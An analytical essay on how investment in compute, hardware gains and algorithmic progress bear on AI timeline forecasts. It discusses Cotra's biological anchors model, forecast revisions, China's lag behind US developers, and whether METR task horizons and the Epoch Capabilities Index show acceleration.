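Better models can then bring in more money. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company had fixed its computing capacity long before demand surged, so revenue rose much faster than cost. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the company's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. This fits the idea that more capable models earn more, but it doesn't show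 how much of the growth came from capability.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter of 2026, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Its compute costs for the first nine months of the year were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half. Some of the new capacity may not have been generating revenue yet.

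Customers' payments cover only part of the next round of spending, and investors provide much of the rest. Anthropic's listing and an accompanying private share sale raised more than $107 billion, including the founders' sales, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The planned buyers in the private sale included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. Anthropic will pay some of their money back to them for compute, so their investment is weaker evidence of outside demand than a customer's payment.

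### What a training dollar buys

Denain and Wu convert a model's training compute into a cost with a simple formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The standard chip assumed here can theoretically do 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves. At 25% utilisation, the chip does about 8.9 × 10^17 operations in an hour (3,600 seconds), so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $225 million.

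The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour for this kind of training. The same run could cost between $120 million and $560 million across those ranges. Published costs for a single model can easily differ by a factor of two or three even if no one has made a mistake.

Growth rates are easier to estimate than individual costs. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation as it did a year earlier. At these rates, a developer that spends $200 million on a training run today would spend about $8.6 billion on one in three years, for 125 times as much computation.

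The factor of 1.4 comes mostly from better hardware, but also from other changes, such as training with less precise numbers. In Denain and Wu's figures, the same chip does about 1.5 times as many operations per second at the lower precision that one of MiniMax's models used. Developers can get that gain only once for each step down in precision, so they can't repeat it every year.

The cost of training has grown much faster than total capital expenditure, which has risen by a factor of about 1.7 a year since 2023. This is possible because the largest training runs began as a tiny part of the total. At these rates their share roughly doubles every year, which can't last indefinitely.

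### How fast are the methods improving?

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute an older and a newer model needed to reach the same performance. If the newer model came out a year later and needed a third as much compute, methods improved threefold in that year. Threefold is about the middle of Bengio and colleagues' range of twofold to sixfold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025, though Scher warns that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. He points out that the usual threefold estimate uses data up to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It therefore leaves out the later training that produced reasoning models.

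That is a good reason to think the threefold figure is too low. But Scher's figure measures how little training compute developers need to reach a capability level that another developer has already reached, which is much easier than reaching it first. A later developer knows that the goal is achievable and can often find out roughly how the leader did it. It can also train on the leader's output, a technique known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. MiniMax's training compute doesn't include the compute Anthropic used to train Claude, so MiniMax's methods look more efficient than they are.

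Developers can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet, so an estimate of threefold to sixfold is more appropriate than one of 16- to 60-fold for forecasting a milestone that no system has reached. The higher figures are more relevant to forecasting how soon other developers will catch up.

### A worked example

Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. This number is invented, and nobody knows the real requirement for AGI or any similar milestone. Spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year, hardware and related factors multiply effective compute by another 1.4, and algorithmic progress multiplies it by another 3.

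Effective compute then grows 14.7-fold a year (3.5 × 1.4 × 3). That is about 3.9 doublings, with 1.8 from spending, 0.5 from hardware and 1.6 from algorithms. A 10,000-fold increase is 13.3 doublings, so it takes about 3.4 years at this rate.

Now suppose spending stays flat from today, so developers still train new models every year but on the same budget. Hardware and algorithms continue to improve, so effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or about 2.1 doublings. The milestone arrives after about 6.4 years. Growth in spending therefore brings the milestone forward by three years, even though it provides slightly less than half of the doublings.

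In one intermediate case, spending on training would grow only as fast as capital expenditure has recently, by a factor of 1.7 a year, and reaching the milestone would take about 4.7 years.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress makes a large difference to how much the money matters:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Spending grows 3.5-fold a year | Spending stays flat | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
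| 2-fold | 4.0 years | 8.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.4 years | 6.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 6-fold | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 16-fold | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 60-fold | 1.6 years | 2.1 years | 0.5 years |

With twofold algorithmic progress, flat spending delays the milestone by almost five years. With 60-fold progress, flat spending barely delays it, though the last two rows use catch-up rates that probably don't apply to a new milestone. Someone who believes that algorithms are improving very quickly should therefore expect the milestone early and expect a fall in investment to delay it only slightly.

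Errors in the estimated requirement also shift the arrival date more when spending is flat. If the milestone turns out to need 100,000 times today's effective compute, it arrives about ten months later than expected with spending growing 3.5-fold, but 19 months later with spending flat.

### When better methods also need compute

The example assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year regardless of spending. This is doubtful, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which need chips.

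GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so under the usual calculation, the whole gain counts as algorithmic progress. But OpenAI's spending on research compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Some of the gain that looks like better ideas came from OpenAI's spending on experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether improvements get harder to find. If a fixed number of experiments always produces the same percentage gain, a flat budget is enough to keep algorithms improving threefold a year. Progress would even speed up a little, because cheaper hardware would allow more experiments. But if each gain takes more experiments than the last, the budget has to grow to keep progress at the same rate.

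In an extreme version of the second case, algorithms have improved threefold a year only because compute for experiments has grown 4.9-fold a year (3.5 from spending times 1.4 from hardware). Experiment compute has therefore doubled 2.3 times a year and efficiency 1.6 times, so each doubling of compute has produced about 0.7 doublings of efficiency. If spending is flat, experiment compute grows by only half a doubling a year, and efficiency by about a third of a doubling, which is about 1.26-fold instead of threefold. The milestone then takes about 16 years instead of 6.4.

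If algorithmic progress falls only halfway to that level, measured in doublings, the milestone takes about nine years. If spending keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, the milestone takes 3.4 years in every version, because the threefold rate already includes the effect of the extra experiments. Flat spending therefore delays the milestone by three years if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on growing compute, by almost six in the middle case and by nearly thirteen in the extreme one.

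The extreme case is probably too pessimistic for a five-to-ten-year forecast. Algorithmic progress wouldn't slow as soon as budgets stopped growing, because developers would still have earlier results to put into practice. Researchers would also choose their experiments more carefully. A company could also move compute from customers to research, though this would help only once. If Anthropic had moved all its customer compute to research in early 2026, its research compute would have risen by at most half, about as much as from 14 months of hardware improvement, and it would have lost its revenue.

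On the other hand, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research compute as on final training runs. A company racing to release better models would be unlikely to do that if it could get the same ideas for much less. This suggests that compute for experiments is valuable, but it doesn't show how quickly progress would slow without more of it. Spending has grown while algorithms have improved throughout the period, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. A few years of flat budgets would provide much better evidence.

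## How much of the change in forecasts is due to investment?

Rising investment can make AI arrive sooner without changing forecasts, because forecasters may have already expected it. Investment explains a change in forecast dates only if companies spent more than forecasters had assumed, or if the spending produced results that surprised them.

There is a good case that investment changed the forecasts. In the earlier worked example, growth in spending provides nearly half of each year's doublings in effective compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The models that changed people's minds were also expensive to develop. When coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025, Wiblin found no better explanation than that developers had used more data, compute and reinforcement learning.

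Anthropic may have bought faster progress directly with Claude Mythos Preview. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the model delivered roughly six months of progress in three months. Progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months. Wiblin attributes the jump to Anthropic training a much larger model (rumoured to be five times the size of its predecessors) sooner than past trends would have predicted. If he's right, one very large training run brought capabilities forward by about three months, but he is relying on two data points and a rumour.

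### The biological anchors model

Few forecasts state how much spending they assume. The best-known one that does is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020 at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She used it to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that makes the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she used the year somebody could afford to train such a system as a stand-in for the year it would exist.

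One half of the model estimates how much training compute transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020, and the other half estimates when a developer could pay for that much compute.

Cotra based her estimate of the requirement on the human brain. She assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and that a transformative model would need to perform about ten times as many, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then made six guesses, or "anchors", about how much training the model would need. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out these anchors and the weight she gave each.

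| Anchor | What training would take | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, quick feedback | A brain-like network that can tell within about 17 minutes of experience whether a change helped | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
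| Neural network, slower feedback | The same brain-like network, with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, very slow feedback | The same network, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Cotra told Filan that the overall range spanned about 22 powers of ten, and she thought people should still be very uncertain after reading her report.

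The other half of the model is much simpler. The price of computation halves every two and a half years, and better methods halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years. Willingness to spend starts at $1 billion for the most expensive training run of 2025 and doubles about every two years. It stops growing at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, roughly the share the US committed to the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

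Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, explains that Cotra based this path on how much cash the largest technology companies held and how much they could borrow. Cotra concluded that by 2040 one of them could put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project to build transformative AI. The final training run might account for a tenth to a half of that, so she settled on about $100 billion for the run.

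With these inputs, the model gives an 8% chance that the necessary compute is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### How much does spending move the model's date?

If companies raised their budgets twice as fast as Cotra assumed, her median forecast would not change. On her path, spending reaches the 1% ceiling in the 2040s, before the median date of 2052. A faster rise would reach the ceiling sooner, but a developer in 2052 would have no more money than before. It would therefore raise only the chance of an early arrival. If the largest training run of 2030 cost ten times what Cotra assumed, the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030 would be about what her model gave for 2032 or 2033.

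Moving the median requires a higher ceiling on spending. If companies were willing to spend 10% of GDP and reached that level by the early 2040s, the model's rates imply a median about four to eight years earlier. The shift would be about four years if algorithms were still improving at that point, and closer to eight if they had reached the limits Cotra also set on algorithmic progress.

Lower spending has a bigger effect. In Cotra's model, spending grows from $1 billion in 2025 to 1% of US GDP, which would be about $540 billion in 2020 dollars by 2052. That is nine doublings. If spending stayed at $1 billion, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would have to provide those doublings instead, which would take about 11 more years if both kept improving and about 23 if only hardware did.

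In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on global risks in which about 30 superforecasters answered questions that happened to match some of the inputs to Cotra's model. They expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and this cost to double only every 8.4 years, which implies a run of about $300 million in 2050. When Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into the model, its median forecast moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

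Spending growth was the biggest cause of the 40-year difference. The superforecasters also expected hardware to get cheaper more slowly than Cotra did, but they expected faster algorithmic progress. By 2023, a training run had already cost more than they expected for the end of 2024. Anyone who had shared their view of spending and believed Cotra's model would have had to move the date decades earlier.

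The superforecasters didn't believe the model, though. With their inputs, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. That question even set a lower bar, requiring only a single year of 15% economic growth. Correcting their low estimate of spending therefore wouldn't have removed most of their scepticism.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

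In August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her main reason was that she now thought AI would only need to automate most of the work of AI research, whereas before she had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. She thought AI researchers with that kind of help could build the rest quickly. If AI made the field ten times faster, a remaining problem that would take people ten years would take one. This also made her more optimistic that training could take relatively little compute. An AI that mainly writes and tests code doesn't need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does, so training with quick feedback, near the low end of her range, might be enough.

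She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. Newer chips were two to three times better than the one she had used as a reference, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and training runs had begun to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. In the model, this correction has the same effect as a tenfold larger budget, though it involves no additional spending.

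Cotra revised her forecast partly because she thought profitable uses of AI would attract more research investment than past trends suggested, which would speed up both hardware and algorithms. Yet Hadshar quotes her as saying that a $1 billion training run by 2025 had become a little less likely, because technology shares had fallen sharply. Her ten-year revision, one of the best documented in the field, came mainly from a new view of what AI would need to do.

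Later updates to this family of models support the same conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's spending forecast was close and that her largest error was in algorithmic progress. *Takeoff speeds update* raises the growth of effective compute in Tom Davidson's model, a descendant of Cotra's, from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. It also cuts the compute needed for AGI by a factor of 10,000, on the grounds that existing systems could already automate something like 1–10% of AI research tasks. That cut alone would bring AGI forward by ten years at the old growth rate, but by less than four at the new one. The model's date for full automation of the economy moves to around 2030, partly because of this judgement about what current AI can do, which is separate from investment.

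### The reasons other forecasters gave

Most forecasters who have explained their revisions cite what AI systems did. Wiblin lists the evidence that changed people's minds in 2026, including programmers leaving Claude Opus 4.5 to build whole games and apps over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. He also mentions METR's task horizon, which doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. He dates the faster progress to the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024.

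*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, extrapolates the same kind of trend. If the task horizon doubled every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The post treats investment only as a reason to doubt this projection, because its author expected growth in compute to start slowing near the end of that period. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 but now expected faster progress, because AI could do very large software jobs when the results were easy to check, and this would help with AI research. The AI Futures Project also based its two big revisions of 2026 on the performance of AI systems rather than on companies' spending.

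It is harder to tell why the surveyed researchers changed their forecasts, because a survey median doesn't show their reasons. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence moved twelve years earlier between 2022 and October 2023. The obvious explanation, inferred only from the timing, is that they had used ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime.

Revenue is the only financial reason that comes up often. Wiblin argues from Anthropic's sales that businesses are getting real value from AI, since it is hard to persuade people to spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless. But customers pay for what a model can do now, so their spending is weak evidence of whether investors are right about 2030.

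Investment also contributed to these revisions, but indirectly. Forecasters changed their minds mostly because the models surprised them, and investment is a large part of why those models existed by then. A forecaster who cites GPT-4, for example, is citing a model that a company spent a lot of money to build.

### Did the dates move when the money did?

The timing suggests that the data-centre boom did not cause the revisions, because the biggest changes in forecast dates did not follow the biggest increases in spending. The twelve-year shift in the AI Impacts survey was complete by October 2023, only about six months into the rapid growth in capital expenditure that Epoch AI measured and before nearly all of the increase.

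Changes in forecasts did not match the timing of investment in 2025 either. Capital expenditure rose by more than half that year, but many people in the field moved their expected dates later. They moved the dates earlier again within a few months, after trying new coding agents.

Investment could still help explain the change if researchers in 2023 anticipated it. Once ChatGPT was popular, they could reasonably have expected companies to invest heavily in AI and revised their forecasts before anyone built a data centre. This may be true of some respondents, but the survey results don't distinguish them from those who were simply impressed by ChatGPT.

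Capital expenditure is the wrong measure here because most of it doesn't pay for frontier training. Spending on the largest training runs was growing before GPT-4, but from a base so small that it hardly showed in the accounts of the big technology companies. GPT-4 was a product of that growth. The timing is therefore evidence against the hundreds of billions of dollars spent after GPT-4 as a cause of the 2023 shift in forecasts, but not against the much smaller sums that paid for GPT-4 itself.

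### When forecasts attract the money

Forecasts also affect investment. Investors who expect AI to do most office work by 2030 are more likely to pay for data centres now than investors who expect this in 2060. Some of the spending is therefore a result of forecasts that AI will arrive early, and the two would be correlated even if the spending did nothing to speed up AI progress.

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster publishes an expected date of 2030 for an AI milestone. A fund manager is convinced and invests $50 billion in data centres. A second forecaster sees the investment, reasons that nobody would risk so much without good grounds, and moves their own date from 2040 to 2033. The second forecaster has learned nothing new about AI from the investment, because the fund manager was relying only on the first forecast.

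But developers can train models in the data centres, so the second forecaster should count the extra compute and estimate its effect in the same way as for any other compute. The investor's confidence doesn't count as independent evidence. Headlines about record spending don't separate the compute from the confidence, and neither do many arguments that AGI must be close because investors are betting so much money on it.

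Much of the spending probably depends on belief about the future. Wiblin estimates that data centres costing about $600 billion a year would need to bring in about $600 billion of revenue a year to give investors a good return. That is far more than they earned in mid-2026, so investors are betting on growth. But some demand already comes from customers who rent chips to run today's models, which doesn't require any view about AGI. The rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% in the months after coding agents became popular, although old chips normally get cheaper.

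*Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a report from the AI research group Convergence Analysis, bases one of its scenarios for transformative AI by 2035 on this loop. In the scenario, developers can't afford enough compute to keep scaling, but their existing systems attract investment that pays for more. They use the added compute to build better systems, which attract more investment. The loop could also work in reverse. If a few expensive models disappointed investors, budgets would shrink, progress would slow and forecast dates would move later, which would discourage further investment.

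Investors' confidence in AI can change quickly, and they were already nervous in the summer of 2026. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's share price fell in July after news that it might underwrite $250 billion of a data centre that OpenAI would run.

### Does China show that the money doesn't matter?

Studying developers whose budgets were limited for reasons other than belief could help separate the effect of spending from the effect of belief. Chinese companies roughly fit this description. Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 forecasters expected China's technology companies to invest less than a tenth as much in data centres as their American counterparts. Yet in July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released K3, which scored about 95% as high as Anthropic's Fable 5 on widely used benchmarks and cost 70% less to use.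 A gap that small suggests a lag of months rather than years, although differences in benchmark scores can't be converted precisely into time.

The Americans seem to have gained very little from ten times the money, which at first sight is evidence against the idea that investment drives progress. There are three common replies.

Chinese companies spend so little on AI because of American export controls. They can't buy Nvidia's best chips, and domestic manufacturers can't make enough good ones because the controls also cover chipmaking equipment. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years and may struggle to find enough to spend it on. The controls don't explain how Chinese companies do so well with so little spending, and if anything they make those results more impressive.

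Distillation does help to explain the results. Chinese developers have been accused of training on American models' outputs, which would give them some of the benefit of American spending for free. If so, K3's quality is partly due to American investment, and Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, because they would have less to learn from.

The third reply is that the headline figures are incomplete. Some Chinese AI spending doesn't appear as capital expenditure, and land, labour and some equipment cost less in China. Companies such as DeepSeek have also invested in getting more out of inferior chips. Hindustan Times judges that these factors and distillation together can't account for the whole difference.

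American spending has mostly bought capacity to serve customers, which China is clearly short of. Some video clips from ByteDance's system take ten hours to process. Zhipu and Alibaba ration certain services, which sell out within minutes, and K3 has a long waiting list. Chinese businesses also spend less than a tenth as much on software as American ones, so there is less revenue to justify building more capacity. A tenfold gap in data-centre spending could therefore accompany a much smaller gap in spending on training.

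Even a tenfold gap in training budgets would produce only a modest lag. At the growth rates estimated earlier, the leaders' effective compute rises 14.7-fold a year, so a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the budget would reach the leaders' current level in about ten months. The comparison with China shows roughly that lag, before any allowance for distillation. The Chinese lag is therefore close to what the standard view of the returns to investment predicts, but it also shows that developers can stay near the frontier without American levels of capital expenditure.

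### What investment explains

By 2020, Cotra and others already assumed that more training compute would keep producing better models. Investment let companies use more compute and test that assumption years earlier than cheaper chips alone would have. In Cotra's model, spending growth after 2025 moves the median forecast one to two decades earlier. For the much closer milestone in the worked example, it moves the date about three years earlier.

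How much of a forecaster's revision is due to investment depends on what the forecaster had assumed. Investment should explain much of the change for someone who expected training budgets to stay small, as the superforecasters of 2022 did, and who also thought progress depended mainly on compute. It explains little of the change for Cotra, who had foreseen the spending and changed her mind about other things. The surveyed researchers are somewhere in between, but nobody has asked them the questions that would show where.

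Investment doesn't explain changes in what forecasters think a milestone requires. When Cotra decided that automating AI research would be enough, or when Kokotajlo cut the task horizon he thought an automated coder would need, the forecast date moved without any change in the speed of progress. A bigger budget also doesn't guarantee new methods. Developers paid for the experiments behind reasoning models, but spending the same money on larger versions of the old models might have achieved much less.

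Forecasters now base most of their early dates on the assumption that spending will keep growing. Another year of record investment should therefore hardly change those dates, while a year of falling investment should move them later.

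## Has progress moved from incremental to exponential?

Many people who give early dates believe that AI progress has become exponential or faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, wrote in spring 2026 that people in Silicon Valley were "debating whether progress is exponential or superexponential" while most others were still asking whether AI had hit a plateau. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) refers to "the exponential trend of AI capabilities" and extends it to the end of 2030 by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of ten GPT models' 80% task horizons. This method assumes exponential growth, so the result can't be evidence for it.

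There is good evidence that AI progress has sped up since 2024, but not for the popular claim that it switched from small, equal steps to growth by a constant factor. The task horizon, which people cite most often as proof of exponential growth, was already growing exponentially in 2019. The main alternative measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, still rises in roughly straight lines.

### The task horizon was already doubling in 2019

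| Model | Release | 50% task horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
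| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

The values from GPT-4 to GPT-5 come from METR (2026), and the three oldest come from an earlier version of METR's test. The last three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data file as it stood after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. The correction lowered the value for Opus 4.5 by about 8%.

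From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon grew about a hundredfold in four years, doubling about every seven months. If it had instead grown by about 50 seconds every year, the best model of late 2025 would have had a horizon of about six minutes. METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, and the exponential matched the data much better than the other two.

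This looked like slow progress at the time because a model that can do nine seconds of a programmer's work is barely more useful than one that can do two. Wiblin says AI was mostly a toy for him three or four years ago. By late 2025, he says, models made so few mistakes that delegating a well-specified task was finally faster than doing it yourself. Steady progress will feel like a sudden change when it crosses a threshold like this.

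METR's time-horizon series effectively ends in spring 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but warned that the tasks it uses can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Todd used Mythos's scores on other tests to estimate its horizon at about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's set takes about 30 hours.

### Has the doubling time become shorter?

METR's estimates depend heavily on the year the trend starts. They also changed in January 2026, when METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228.

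| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 89-day figure is the most dramatic but also the least reliable. It rests on only a few models, and METR gives no interval for it. Its 2024 start date also favours fast growth, because it leaves out most of a slow period but includes the whole recovery that followed. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the horizon rose only from 3.5 minutes to about 6 minutes, the figure for GPT-4o.

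The new tasks also had an effect, lowering METR's estimates for the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raising the one for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the line between them steeper, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

Later estimates of the doubling time are close to the middle row of the table. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* uses METR's results file and reports 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with a different statistical method and got 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. About four months is therefore a better estimate of the recent doubling time than 89 days.

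A rough check using only three models gives a similar result. The horizon doubled every 7.3 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and every 4.6 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, including the slow stretch. METR's intervals are wide, so these figures could be off by a fair amount. But the acceleration would disappear only if GPT-4's true horizon was at the very top of its interval and Opus 4.6's was at the very bottom, which would make the doubling time about 6.3 months in both periods. That combination is unlikely, especially since METR says that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the values for individual models.

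### Straight lines on one scale, doublings on another

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many of the same models as the task horizon, but it has risen roughly linearly, at one rate from 2022 to 2024 and at a faster rate since. Epoch AI puts the rate since 2024 at about 15 points a year. If the task horizon doubles every four months, each doubling corresponds to a gain of about five ECI points.

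Progress in the same models can reasonably be called incremental when measured by the ECI or exponential when measured by the task horizon. It has been faster since 2024 on both measures, with bigger increments on the ECI and a shorter doubling time for the task horizon.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show how close the two descriptions are. They estimated an ability score for each AI system from METR's data, using human completion times to help judge how hard each task is, though the scores themselves aren't in units of time. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's task horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). So METR's data contain a score that rises in roughly straight lines, much like the ECI, and the exponential growth appears when METR expresses that score as human working time.

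A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a system works through a task in steps, has the same small chance of failing at each step, and can't recover from a failure. The number of steps it can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by the failure rate.

| Success at each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |

Accuracy, in the left column, rises by less each time, while task length, in the right column, doubles. The same progress can therefore look like diminishing returns or exponential growth, depending on which is measured.

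Real systems' failures don't closely follow the simple model. In that model, the 80% task horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth (70 minutes compared with 12 hours). Tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, and the simple model leaves out this variation.

Human working time is easier to interpret than ECI points, but equal multiples of it don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

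The change of pace in 2024 is more informative than the word "exponential" because it appears on both measures. Stretching or shrinking a scale evenly can't bend a straight line. An uneven scale could, but both measures' scales would have to be uneven at the same point.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough test of whether progress has sped up. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% task horizon, an index based on several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

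Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a line with at most one bend, at whatever date fits best
- five curves that get steadily steeper, from one that barely bends to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date

The task horizon is expressed as a logarithm, so for that measure a straight line means exponential growth and an upward bend means faster-than-exponential growth.

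A flexible curve will nearly always fit old data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later models. It fitted the curve to early models only and measured the error in its predictions for the later ones, then added one more observation to the early group and repeated the process. For the ECI, the early group initially ended in June 2024. The main score was the average error on models up to six months ahead.

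Epoch AI then left out individual observations, or blocks of them, to see whether the winner changed. It also ran the full analysis on four versions of the data, including one designed so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions stayed the same.

The ECI, the task horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the three measures best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves predicted individual measures about as well, so the test supports a faster pace but doesn't show exactly how fast it is or whether it is still rising.

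This result also depends on hindsight. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a line to, so nobody could have used the best-fitting curve to predict the change. Epoch AI adds that the distinction between reasoning models and other models isn't clear-cut. The test can't separate the effects of three changes that developers made over the same few months: more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and training models to write out their reasoning.

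WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike in the conditions developers have recently trained them for. That could explain the result, but so could the limited data, which covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have concentrated on them. Because the three measures draw on such similar skills, they are less persuasive than three unrelated ones would be. They show that progress sped up on work a computer can check, but they provide little evidence about other work.

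### Are the gains from reasoning models a one-off?

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, argues that it probably won't last, because developers started with very little reinforcement learning and could at first increase it much faster than their total budgets.

Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning and raises that share to 50% over two years, while total training compute grows fivefold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that the share can at most double, so growth in reinforcement learning compute has to fall back towards fivefold a year. If progress since 2024 came mainly from an increase like this, progress should slow as well.

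*METR Time Horizons* expects that in 2026 or 2027 the doubling time for task horizons will go back from about three and a half months to seven. The earlier gains would remain. Two years at the faster pace leave models with task horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have had, so the boom would have brought progress forward by about two years even if it ended immediately.

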